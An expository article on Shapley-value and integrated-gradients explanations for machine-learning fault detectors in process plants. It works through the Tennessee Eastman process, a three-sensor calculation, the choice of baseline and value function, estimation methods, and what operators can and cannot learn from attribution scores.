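# Shapley-Value Explanations in Industrial Fault Diagnosis and Their Limits for Plant Operators

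## What operators need when a plant goes wrong

Process plants turn raw materials into products such as fuel, plastics, paper and cement, usually in a continuous flow. Automatic controllers do most of the minute-to-minute work, and operators step in at start-up, at shutdown and when something breaks. Engineers have begun to add machine-learning models that monitor the plant's sensors for early signs of a fault. The more accurate models tend to give a result without a reason, so developers add an explanation afterwards. The explanation is often a set of attribution scores, which measure how much each sensor's reading contributed to the model's output. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. Researchers disagree about how much these scores help operators, and the disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what operators have to do during a fault.

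### A reactor whose cooling weakens

Cooling water flowing through a jacket around a stirred tank can carry away the heat from a chemical reaction inside. A sensor sends the tank's temperature to a controller, which compares it with a target (the setpoint) and opens or closes the cooling-water valve to shrink the difference. The sensor, controller and valve form a control loop. Engineers call the temperature the controlled variable and the valve position the manipulated variable.

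Cooling can weaken because the water arrives warmer than usual, deposits build up on the jacket wall (fouling), or the valve sticks. With warmer water or fouling, the temperature rises slowly, the controller opens the valve further, and the temperature returns to its setpoint, so anyone watching only the temperature sees nothing wrong. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, simulate the fouling case in a reactor. The valve keeps opening until it is fully open, after which cooling alone cannot hold the temperature. A temperature alarm would sound only after that point. The remedy is then to cut the feed so that the reaction makes less heat.

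A disturbance can move a valve a long way while barely changing the variable the loop controls. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a test on different equipment, a simulated distillation column whose pressure depends on condenser cooling water. When the water became 3 K warmer, the pressure strayed by at most 0.011 bar, but the valve went from about 60% to 69% open, using nearly a quarter of its remaining travel.

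### The Tennessee Eastman process

Companies rarely publish data from real faults, so most research on fault diagnosis uses a simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Eastman Chemical modelled it on a real process, changing the chemistry and operating conditions to protect trade secrets, and its engineers Downs and Vogel published it in 1993. Gases react in a reactor and release heat. A condenser cools the outflow, a separator splits vapour from liquid, a compressor returns most of the vapour to the reactor, and a stripper removes leftover reactants from the two liquid products.

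Without its controllers, the plant soon drifts out of its permitted range and shuts down. According to a University of Maryland teaching exercise, *Tuning The Reactor Cooling Water Temperature Loop*, the reactor causes this instability and closing the coolant loop removes it. That loop can also mask a cooling fault, but operators cannot switch it off to see the fault more clearly because the plant needs it to keep running.

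The simulator has 41 measured variables and 12 manipulated ones. The usual datasets leave out one of the latter, which gives 52. Of the measurements, 22 are continuous readings of pressure, temperature, level and flow, and 19 are chemical analyses that arrive every 6 or 15 minutes, with a delay as long again. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, list the twenty standard faults, which fall into these groups:

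| Faults | What goes wrong | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Composition of a mixed feed stream | Step change |
| 3 | Temperature of feed D | Step change |
| 4, 5 | Cooling-water inlet temperature: reactor (4), condenser (5) | Step change |
| 6, 7 | Loss of feed A (6), loss of supply pressure for feed C (7) | Step change |
| 8 | Composition of the mixed feed stream | Random variation |
| 9, 10 | Temperatures of feeds D and C | Random variation |
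| 11, 12 | Cooling-water inlet temperature: reactor (11), condenser (12) | Random variation |
| 13 | Speed of the reactions | Slow drift |
| 14, 15 | Cooling-water valve: reactor (14), condenser (15) | Sticking |
| 16–20 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Some datasets add a twenty-first fault, a valve fixed in one position. *An extended Tennessee Eastman simulation dataset for fault-detection and decision support systems* (Reinartz, Kulahci and Ravn, 2021) includes 28 faults at several strengths and in six operating modes.

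Fault 4 is the weakening reactor described above. *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE* describes a simulation that ran the plant normally for 144 hours, then raised the cooling-water temperature, at about a third of the fault's full strength, for another 108. It plots the results on two control charts, each combining five readings into one measure of distance from normal. The chart of the controlled variables (reactor pressure, level and temperature, and two liquid levels downstream) crossed its limit only a few times, so an analyst could fairly have concluded that nothing had happened. The chart of the manipulated variables showed the disturbance plainly, and the individual plots linked it to an increase in reactor cooling-water flow. The reactor stayed close to its setpoint. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in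 Industrial Processes* (2025) lists the base temperature as 120.40 °C.

Fault 4 begins at the inlet of the reactor's cooling water, but the variable list includes the water's temperature only at the outlet, so none of the 52 variables measures the cause directly. A ranking of them can at most point to a nearby effect, such as the cooling-water flow, and a person must still work out the cause.

### Detecting a fault, naming it and finding where it began

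Fault detection means deciding that the plant has left normal operation. The simplest detectors compare each reading with limits computed from fault-free running. *From Detection to Action* (2026), for example, sets the limits for a cooled reactor at three standard deviations either side of the mean. Fault diagnosis means deciding which fault has occurred and where it began. The root cause is the first event in the chain that produced the abnormal readings. In the reactor example, "the reactor is not behaving normally" is a detection, "its cooling is impaired" is part of a diagnosis, and "the water supply has warmed" is the root cause.

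An explanation method can only help with faults that the underlying model detects, and detection is not a solved problem. Chiang and Braatz (2002), in *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, compared each variable's recent behaviour with its history and missed none of the faulty samples in fault 4. The neural network that Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested in 2026 scored 0.515 on the same fault, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two design choices probably explain the gap. The network's alarm score averages the error over 35 variables, which dilutes a change concentrated in one of them, and the preprocessing subtracts each time window's mean, which removes a steady shift. The network did far better on the faults that vary at random, mostly scoring around 0.9.

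Once a detector has fired, the number of abnormal readings grows quickly. When Chiang and Braatz followed fault 6, the loss of feed A, only the feed valve's position was abnormal after fifteen minutes. After two hours 21 of the 52 variables were abnormal, and after twenty hours 46 were. The feed valve still had the highest score at two hours, which Chiang and Braatz count as finding the root cause. On the stricter definition, this narrowly misses the root cause, because the feed failed first and the controller then opened the valve to make up for the missing flow. Chiang and Braatz use the term fault *identification* for picking out the variables most closely tied to a fault's origin, and they present it as a way to send operators and engineers to the right part of the plant. Attribution scores do this kind of job, which is useful but is not a diagnosis.

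### Who needs an explanation, and how soon

Different people would do different things with the news that the reactor's cooling has weakened.

| Person | Task | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Decide whether to intervene now, and how | Around ten minutes per alarm |
| Field operator | Go to the reactor and check the valve, the pump and the water supply | Part of a shift |
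| Process engineer | Work out why the jacket fouls and how often to clean it | Days or weeks |
| Model developer | Check that the detector responds to the right signals, and retrain it if not | No live deadline |

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, part of a chemical engineers' body, says an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, act, and see the reading turn back. It defines an alarm flood as more than about ten alarms in ten minutes. At the average pace, those alarms would take over an hour and a half to handle.

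Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021), in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, distinguish between users in much the same way. Operators face the most time pressure, and their expertise depends heavily on experience of the particular plant. Process engineers have more theoretical knowledge and more time, though some watch several plants at once. The group, most of them at the automation company ABB, drew on their own industrial projects and present their conclusions as theses that still need testing. They also note that operators switch off an advanced controller when they lose confidence in it, and expect operators to do the same with unexplained models. Studies with real operators are needed to find out whether they would keep using models that come with explanations.

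In those minutes, according to Vyas and colleagues, operators read the alarms, trends, written procedures, piping diagrams and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions), then choose a way to reach a safe state without a shutdown. *The Role of Process History in Reducing False Alarms* (Mahoney, Koltsova and Brooks, 2016) reduces the choice to three options. The operator can bring the unit back to normal, hold it in a degraded but stable state while waiting for maintenance, or shut it down gently. If all of these fail, automatic trips and relief valves take over, causing anything from a few minutes' disturbance to days of lost production.

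When a reactor's cooling weakens, the right response depends on the root cause. Warmer supply water may affect other units too, so the operator needs to check the cooling tower or call whoever runs it. Fouling requires reducing the feed now and cleaning later. A sticking valve requires sending a field operator. Warmer water and fouling can look much the same on the screen, with the valve further open than usual, so an operator who sees only "cooling-water valve abnormal" still has to find the cause before choosing a response.

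### A test of a usable explanation

The process industries already have rules for telling an operator that something is wrong. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) recounts that until the 1970s, every alarm took up physical space on a control-room panel, so engineers had to justify each one. Software made alarms easy to add, and they multiplied. Two documents now set the rules for managing them. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the current edition of Publication 191 from EEMUA, an association of equipment users. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) is the international standard IEC 62682, which models the operator's work as detecting, diagnosing and responding. Under the standard's definition, an alarm must indicate a condition that needs "a timely response", so a pump that someone stopped on purpose is not an alarm.

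Before an alarm goes live, a team reviews it and writes down why it exists. The safety consultancy exida says this record should contain the alarm's cause, consequence, corrective action and time to respond. An internal BP form has fields for the same four items and uses a gas detector as its example. The cause is an object blocking the detector's light beam, the consequence is that gas could build up undetected, and the response is to send a field operator to look. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, wants operators to have time to complete the defined response before conditions get worse. An alarm from a machine-learning model comes with none of this information. Nobody has written down its cause in advance, because such models are valued for reacting to combinations of readings that nobody listed.

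The test's other source is research on how people explain things to each other. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed this research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and drew four findings from it. Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. They are selected, because people want only one or two of the many causes. They are causal, and people find a cause more satisfying than a probability. They are also social, because they are part of a conversation and are fitted to what the listener already knows. Kotriwala and colleagues draw on this last finding when they ask for explanations adapted to the recipient's situation.

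Neither the alarm guidance nor Miller's review states a test for machine-learning explanations in a control room, but together they suggest one with four questions:

1. **Can the operator check the claim?** It should contrast the present with normal running, in readings the operator can call up or a field operator can inspect.
2. **Can the operator locate the fault?** It should name one or two pieces of equipment where the trouble began, and keep causes apart from effects.
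3. **Can the operator judge the urgency?** It should indicate what happens if nobody acts, and roughly when. This comes from the alarm guidance alone; Miller's findings have no counterpart.
4. **Can the operator choose an action?** It should separate causes that call for different responses.

For the reactor, an adequate message to the operator might read: "The temperature is normal, but the cooling valve is open much further than usual for this feed rate and is still opening. The jacket is probably fouling. At the present rate, the valve will be fully open before the end of the shift. Reduce the feed and book a cleaning." A process engineer could do without the forecast of when the valve will be fully open. A model developer instead needs a faithful account of which inputs affected the model's output, even when that output is wrong about the plant.

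When an AI safety component counts as high-risk, Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act, cited in the EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, require that users be able to interpret its output and that people can oversee it effectively. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in gas, water and electricity supply, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products under EU safety legislation.

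A chart of attribution scores is most relevant to locating a fault, and there are four views on its usefulness. Defenders hold that carefully computed scores lead people to the faulty equipment faster than an unexplained alarm would. Critics of Shapley values reply that the scores describe the model's arithmetic rather than the plant, and can give weight to the wrong sensor because of how they are defined mathematically. Others would explain alarms in terms operators already use, such as the limit a reading has crossed, a similar past case, or the change that would have prevented the alarm. Advocates of causal methods want to build knowledge of cause and effect in the plant into the diagnosis from the start, so that it identifies a cause instead of ranking symptoms.

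## How a Shapley value is computed for a fault alarm

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among the people who earned it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Fault-diagnosis software uses the same arithmetic to divide an alarm among sensors. With three sensors, the calculation can be done by hand, which makes it easier to see how much the result depends on the developer's choices.

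### From a game to a model

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the profit is known for every possible group. To find one employee's share, start with an empty office, let people arrive one at a time, and note how much the profit rises when that employee walks in. The rise depends on who is already there, so repeat this for every order of arrival and take the average. For player *i* out of *n* players, the formula is:

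$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all players, *S* is any group without player *i*, and *v(S)* is what that group earns. The bracket holds the marginal contribution, which is what *i* adds to *S*. The fraction is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

For a fault detector, the sensors are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The output may be a fault probability, an autoencoder's reconstruction error or a statistical alarm index. The readings stay fixed at their values during the alarm, and only the set of readings treated as known varies. A model normally needs all its inputs, so the developer has to add a value function, which gives the output when only some inputs are known. The payoff must also be zero when there are no players, but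 a detector gives some fault probability even with no known readings. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) therefore subtracts the output with no known readings from every output.

### Three sensors and one alarm

Consider an invented detector for the cooled reactor, with sensors for coolant flow (C), reactor temperature (T) and outlet concentration (A). It raises an alarm with a fault probability of 0.95. The value function gives these outputs:

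| Known readings | Fault probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| C | 0.25 |
| T | 0.15 |
| A | 0.10 |
| C and T | 0.65 |
| C and A | 0.35 |
| T and A | 0.25 |
| C, T and A | 0.95 |

Three sensors can go in six orders. In the order C, T, A, the coolant flow lifts the probability from 0.05 to 0.25 and so contributes 0.20. The temperature then adds 0.40 and the concentration 0.30. The other orders work the same way:

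| Order | C adds | T adds | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, T, A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C, A, T | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| T, C, A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| T, A, C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A, C, T | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A, T, C | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.425** | **0.325** | **0.15** |

The averages are the Shapley values. They sum to 0.90, the difference between 0.95 and 0.05. Temperature makes the largest contribution in three of the orders and coolant flow in the other three, so coolant flow ranks first only because of the averaging.

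The case for averaging in this way rests on four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the whole payoff, here 0.90.
- **Symmetry:** two sensors that add the same amount to every set of other sensors get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a sensor that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if two detectors' outputs are added together, each sensor's scores are added too.

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the payoff satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. It splits the payoff into pieces, each of which appears only when every member of a particular group is present. In the example, C alone brings 0.20 and T alone brings 0.10. Together they bring 0.60, so the remaining 0.30 belongs to the pair. Similar subtractions give 0.05 to the pair C and A, 0.05 to the pair T and A, and 0.15 to all three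 together. By symmetry and efficiency, a group's members share its piece equally. By the dummy axiom, features outside the group get nothing, and by additivity, the shares can be summed. Coolant flow gets 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.425, the same score as before. A bar chart of the three scores would not show that less than half of this comes from the coolant reading alone.

Other sets of axioms lead to the same formula. Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* replaced additivity and the dummy axiom with a monotonicity condition: a player who contributes at least as much to every group in one game as in another cannot get a lower score in the first. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) adapted Young's result to machine learning and introduced the name SHAP. Lundberg and Lee thought symmetry followed from their other conditions.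 Van Batenburg disproved this with a scheme that credits inputs in one fixed order, which meets the other conditions but gives scores of 2 and 1 to two interchangeable inputs. Symmetry is therefore needed to rule out favouring one order. Some causal methods drop it so that they can count causes before effects.

### What the scores state and what they leave out

The score for coolant flow means that learning this reading raised the fault probability by 0.425 on average, over all the orders in which the readings could become known. It does not mean that the coolant has a 42.5% chance of being the cause. It also does not predict the effect of making only the coolant reading unknown again, which would lower the fault probability by 0.70, from 0.95 to 0.25.

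A positive score does not indicate whether a sensor reading is high or low. Coolant flow may be high because the controller has opened the valve to compensate for fouling, or low because a pump is failing, and either could produce a score of 0.425. The scores also do not indicate the order of events, because the calculation averages over every ordering of the sensors, including those that put an effect before its cause.

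Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, describe an overheating machine tool for which the explanation points to temperature whether the cause is the thermostat, the coolant or a clogged nozzle. On the four-question test for a usable explanation, an operator can use the reactor's scores to decide which reading to check and where to start looking, but not to predict when the cooling will run out or to choose between cutting the feed and sending someone to the valve.

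### The choice of baseline

Every score is relative to a reference state of the plant, called the baseline. A linear model multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results. Lundberg and Lee show that if the inputs to such a model are independent, a sensor's score is its weight times the difference between its reading and its average, so the effect of the baseline is easy to calculate.

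Suppose a detector's fault score rises by 0.01 for each extra litre of coolant per minute and by 0.05 for each degree of reactor temperature. The plant is running at a high feed rate, so it needs more cooling than usual. The coolant flow is 130 litres per minute and the temperature is 124 °C.

| Baseline | Flow and temperature in the baseline | Score for flow | Score for temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
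| Average over the year | 100 L/min, 120 °C | 0.01 × 30 = **0.30** | 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 |
| Normal running at this feed rate | 120 L/min, 120 °C | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 0.05 × 4 = **0.20** |

The model and the readings are the same in both rows, but the top-ranked sensor changes. Both rankings are correct, but for different questions. An operator usually needs the second ranking, because a high flow is expected at a high feed rate. A process engineer studying cooling-water use might want the first.

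Some baselines are poor choices. With raw readings, a baseline of zero represents a reactor with no coolant flow, which is far from normal operation. A baseline sampled from all of a fault classifier's training data would include periods when the plant was faulty, so the scores would no longer be relative to normal operation. An operator can interpret a ranking only if the chart states its baseline.

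### What replaces an unknown reading

The value function has to fill in each unknown reading. The simplest rule uses a single baseline value, but developers more often average over many stored readings, commonly in one of two ways.

The *marginal* version keeps the known readings and fills in the rest from stored records, ignoring any connection between the two. With 100 records, the developer puts the known readings into each one, runs the model 100 times and averages the outputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this gives the same scores as computing Shapley values against each record separately and averaging the results.

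Ignoring the connections between variables can create plant states that never occur in normal running. Suppose the cooling valve is fully open and the coolant flow is high. To find what the valve position contributes, the marginal version combines a fully open valve with ordinary flow. On a real plant, that combination would suggest a different fault, such as a blocked pipe or a weak pump. The model may not have been trained on such a state, so its output there could be almost anything. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the everyday example of a person under 16 with a driving licence.

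The *conditional* version fills in the unknown readings with values that usually accompany the known ones, so a fully open valve comes with a high flow. This avoids impossible states, but it shares credit among correlated sensors, including sensors the model does not use. Rozenfeld derives the formula for a linear model with two correlated inputs. Suppose a detector uses the reactor temperature, with a weight of 1, and ignores the coolant's outlet temperature. The two temperatures have a correlation of 0.9, and both are two standard deviations above average. The marginal version gives the reactor temperature a score of 2 and the outlet temperature 0, while the conditional version gives them 1.1 and 0.9.

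Researchers disagree about which version is better. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Rozenfeld replies that the conditional version treats correlation as if it were causation, and that the marginal version's problems are practical, such as sparse data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. The marginal version describes how the model computes its output, while the conditional version also reflects relationships in the data.

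This suggests using marginal scores for a developer who wants to know which inputs a fault detector uses. The choice is harder for an operator. Conditional scores may highlight a group of sensors around the faulty equipment, which could help the operator find the area but makes it harder to tell cause from effect. Marginal scores don't reveal causes in the plant either, because they correspond to changing the numbers that enter the computer, as Chen and colleagues explain. For example, replacing the coolant reading with a normal one leaves the temperature reading unchanged, whereas restoring the real flow would also cool the reactor.

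Conditional scores are also harder to compute because the distribution they need is usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. Averaging over past records that match the known readings fails badly with continuous sensors. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider an input whose every reading is unique in the data. Once any one reading is known, the only matching record is the input itself. The first sensor in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every sensor the same score. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be. Chen and colleagues see more promise in training a second model to fill in the missing readings or to predict the output without them.

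Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then assumed independent inputs to make the calculation practical. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose method, therefore uses the marginal version by default. The uniqueness theorem holds for any value function once someone has chosen it, but it doesn't determine which one to choose. Critics of Shapley values base some of their formal objections on this gap. Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they conclude that the many versions in use make the uniqueness result "meaningless".

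### Estimating the scores

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible set of known sensors. There are 8 sets for three sensors and about a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey give roughly twenty sensors as the practical limit. The 52 variables of the Tennessee Eastman process have about 4.5 quadrillion sets. At a million model runs per second, an exact answer would take more than 140 years.

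For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact scores quickly. For other models, the software has to estimate the scores, for example by averaging the contributions over a random sample of orders. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. It runs the model on a selection of sets and finds one number per sensor such that the numbers of the known sensors, added to the starting output, come as close as possible to the model's outputs. The scores must sum exactly to the full change in output. A set of *k* sensors out of *n* gets this weight in the regression:

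$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

In the three-sensor example, all six incomplete sets have a weight of 1/3, and the regression reduces to two steps. The first step averages what each sensor adds when it comes first and when it comes last, which gives 0.45 for coolant flow, 0.35 for temperature and 0.175 for concentration. These add up to 0.975, which is 0.075 too high, so the second step subtracts 0.025 from each. The results are 0.425, 0.325 and 0.15, the exact Shapley values.

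With more sensors, the weights are highest for very small and very large sets, and KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the sets. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that the results approach the exact values as the sample grows to include all the sets, but that practical samples are often orders of magnitude smaller. Repeating the calculation for the same alarm may therefore change the order of sensors with similar scores. KernelSHAP still compares well with newer methods. *PolySHAP* (2026) cites a recent benchmark that places it among the most accurate estimators, though the PolySHAP method, which also models interactions between inputs, did better in its developers' tests.

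Newer, adaptive methods choose each set based on the results so far. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts the extra computing this requires by a factor of up to 1,634. Its method was more accurate on average than the best non-adaptive ones in the same total time, if one model run takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs are enough. At a tenth of a second per run, 3,000 runs take five minutes, half of the ten minutes an operator has for an average alarm. With a detector that runs in a millisecond, they would take three seconds, and adaptive selection would help less.

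### Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP

Neural networks allow a different shortcut, because software can calculate their gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. Integrated gradients moves all the readings together in a straight line from the baseline *x′* to their values in the alarm, *x*. Along the way it averages each sensor's gradient, then multiplies the average by the total change in that sensor's reading:

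$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Between 20 and 300 steps along the line are usually enough. The scores again sum to the difference between the alarm output and the baseline output. The method does not work for decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

Integrated gradients comes from an extension of Shapley's idea to continuous quantities, and its scores can differ from ordinary Shapley values. For example, a model might take two readings, each scaled so that 0 is normal and 1 is its value in the alarm, and output the first times the square of the second. The output is 1 when both readings are at their alarm values and 0 when either is normal, so each reading has a Shapley value of ½. Integrated gradients gives ⅓ to the first reading and ⅔ to the second, because the output is more sensitive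 to the second as both readings move together from normal to their alarm values.

GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines. It repeatedly picks a random record as the baseline and a random point on the line from there to the alarm. It then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the alarm readings and the baseline, and averages the results:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

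This method takes little compute and avoids relying on a single baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe it as estimating an expected Shapley value. But in the two-reading example, with normal operation as the only baseline, its scores get closer to the integrated-gradients scores of ⅓ and ⅔ as the number of samples grows. Two charts with "SHAP" in their titles can therefore rank the same sensors differently even without sampling error.

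### When the input is a stretch of time

A slow fault such as fouling appears as a trend, so many detectors use a window of recent readings. If each reading counts as a separate input, a window of 100 readings from each of 52 sensors has 5,200 inputs. Neighbouring readings from one sensor are also strongly correlated, which worsens the problem of impossible plant states. For example, replacing one reading in the middle of a smooth temperature curve creates a spike that no real reactor would produce.

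*Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jutte and Odyurt, 2026) describes two variants designed to speed up the calculation and account for dependence over time. TimeSHAP scores individual data points, and WindowSHAP scores segments of the series. In the example above, segments of ten readings would reduce the 5,200 inputs to 520, and treating each sensor's whole history as one input would reduce them to 52.

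Grouping inputs changes what the Shapley values measure as well as the amount of computation. In the three-sensor example, the separate scores for coolant flow and temperature add up to 0.75, but their joint score is 0.725 if they count as one player. The concentration's score rises from 0.15 to 0.175, although the model and the readings are the same.

Jutte and Odyurt grouped the input differently. Their model uses the electrical current that a small computer draws to detect a failed fan or an unsteady power supply. They split the current signal into five components, including its local average level, its peaks and its rapid fluctuations, and treated each component as a player. Five players have only 32 possible sets, so the calculation could cover all of them. They replaced missing components with samples from the training data, because a signal with no rapid fluctuations, for example,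 would be unrealistic.

The level of the current had the largest scores, and many errors occurred where the levels of normal and faulty running overlapped. Jutte and Odyurt reasoned that a longer window would include more changes of level. Lengthening it from 100 to 400 readings raised accuracy from 83.8% to 92.3%. The developers would have found the same improvement by trying several window lengths without any scores, so the result shows that the scores were a useful hint, but not that they were necessary. An operator would probably get less from such scores, since knowing that the level of the current matters most does not help them decide whether to check the fan or the power supply.

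## The case for attribution scores as a guide to the faulty equipment

People who favour attribution scores point out that operators still have to find the fault after an alarm. A plant may have hundreds of signals, and a single fault soon disturbs many of them, as the loss of feed A did in the Tennessee Eastman process. Bhakte and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Counterfactual Explanations to Support Digitalized Plant Operations*, argue that operators struggle to understand a model's output in time if they have to consider every variable. They say a short list of the variables behind the output makes it easier to understand and helps the plant recover faster.

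### Why an imperfect list can still save time

Suppose 21 sensors are abnormal, one of them sits on the faulty equipment, and the operator checks them one at a time. In random order, finding that sensor takes 11 checks on average. Suppose a chart then highlights three sensors, and the right one is among them seven times out of ten. If it is among them, the operator finds it in two checks on average. If it isn't, the operator checks all three and then needs another 9.5 checks on average to find it among the remaining 18. Overall, the search takes about five checks on average, less than half as many as in random order.

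With these numbers, the chart saves time if it includes the right sensor more than one time in seven, the rate for three sensors picked at random. The top-scoring sensor can be useful even if it measures an effect of the fault rather than the root cause, as long as it is on the faulty equipment. The calculation assumes that the operator recognises the fault on reaching it and keeps looking after three misses, but an operator who trusts the chart too much might stop there.

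Methods such as KernelSHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a plant can use them on decision trees, neural networks or a supplier's proprietary detector. The scores themselves also don't require a library of past faults. A detector trained only on normal operation can raise an alarm for a fault that nobody has seen before, and the operator still gets a ranked list of inputs. A fault classifier lacks this advantage because the classifier itself needs labelled examples of each fault.

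Defenders of the scores rely on people to identify causes. Suppose a chart for the cooled reactor ranks the cooling-valve position first, followed by the coolant's outlet temperature and the reactor temperature. The operator knows that the controller opens the valve when the reactor runs hot, so the valve's movement is probably a response to the heat. The operator can then check the water supply, the jacket and the valve itself.

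This division of labour depends on someone who knows the equipment well. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) warns that machine shops may lack the expertise to turn a chart of scores into a decision to replace a cutting tool. An experienced control-room operator is better able to interpret the scores, but may have only ten minutes to do so.

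### Integrated gradients on a fault classifier

*An explainable artificial intelligence based approach for interpretation of fault classification results* (Bhakte, Pakkiriswamy and Srinivasan, 2022) uses integrated gradients to explain a neural network that sorts plant readings into normal operation and known faults. The method takes the plant's normal state as its baseline and calculates the scores over a window of samples, which limits the effect of noise.

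The method also has a rule for how many variables to show. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest and divides each score by the next, a ratio the team calls inseparability. A ratio near 1 means that two neighbouring variables matter about equally, and a large ratio marks a natural place to end the list. With invented scores of 0.42, 0.38, 0.05 and 0.04, the ratios are 1.1, 7.6 and 1.25. If the developer sets the threshold at 3, the operator sees the first two variables. The list can therefore be short for a simple fault and longer for one that affects several variables equally.

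Bhakte and Srinivasan later used the same selection step on a simulated cooled reactor with six measured variables. A fault made the coolant colder, which cooled the reactor, slowed the reaction and left more of the raw material unreacted. The operator's plots showed coolant temperature, reactor temperature and outlet concentration. Coolant temperature is the closest of these to the cause, and someone who knows the reactor could work out that the other two changes followed from it.

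Early in this fault, the network gave catalyst deactivation a probability of 0.42 and the correct fault only 0.34. The coolant temperature was already plotted, so an operator could have noticed the drop and questioned the diagnosis. This is a good argument for showing the readings behind a fault label, though no operator took part in the simulation.

The 2022 team considered an explanation successful if it accurately identified the variables behind the network's output for a particular sample. They tested the method on a numerical example and the Tennessee Eastman process. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), who compared integrated gradients with SHAP in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, point out that the Tennessee Eastman test covered only six faults, all easy to recognise.

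A follow-up from the same team, *Enhancing Operator's Trust in AI-Based Process Monitoring Technologies* (2022), acknowledges a more serious limit. Many plants have several normal operating modes, such as different production rates. With a single baseline, the method treats a move to another normal mode as a change to explain, and gives wrong explanations even when there is no fault. The team proposes a separate baseline for each mode and a program that uses live data to choose between them. This should help if the program recognises the mode correctly, which may be difficult when a fault distorts the readings.

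### SHAP on a single measure of plant health

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fault Diagnosis of Industrial Processes* (Jang, Pilario and colleagues, 2025; first published online in 2023) uses an adversarial autoencoder to detect faults. The autoencoder learns from normal readings alone, so its training needs no labelled faults. It compresses the readings into a short code and then rebuilds them from that code. During training, a second network pushes the codes towards a chosen statistical distribution, which gives the detector a clear standard for normal codes.

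The diagnosis has four steps:

1. Measure how far the code lies from normal, and how much the rebuilt readings differ from the real ones.
2. Combine the two in a weighted average, which gives one number for the health of the whole plant.
3. Use SHAP to divide the change in that number among the variables.
4. Plot the scores as a contribution map, and group similar score patterns into *fault maps*.

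The two measurements in the first step detect different problems. If feed, heat and cooling all rise together in their usual proportions, the autoencoder may rebuild the readings well even though the plant is far from its normal state. The unusual code reveals the change. If the cooling valve is wide open but the flow is low, the rebuilt readings will probably be wrong because the usual relationship between valve and flow no longer holds. The additivity axiom makes a sensor's Shapley value for the combined number the weighted average of its values for the two measurements, so one chart can cover both kinds of problem.

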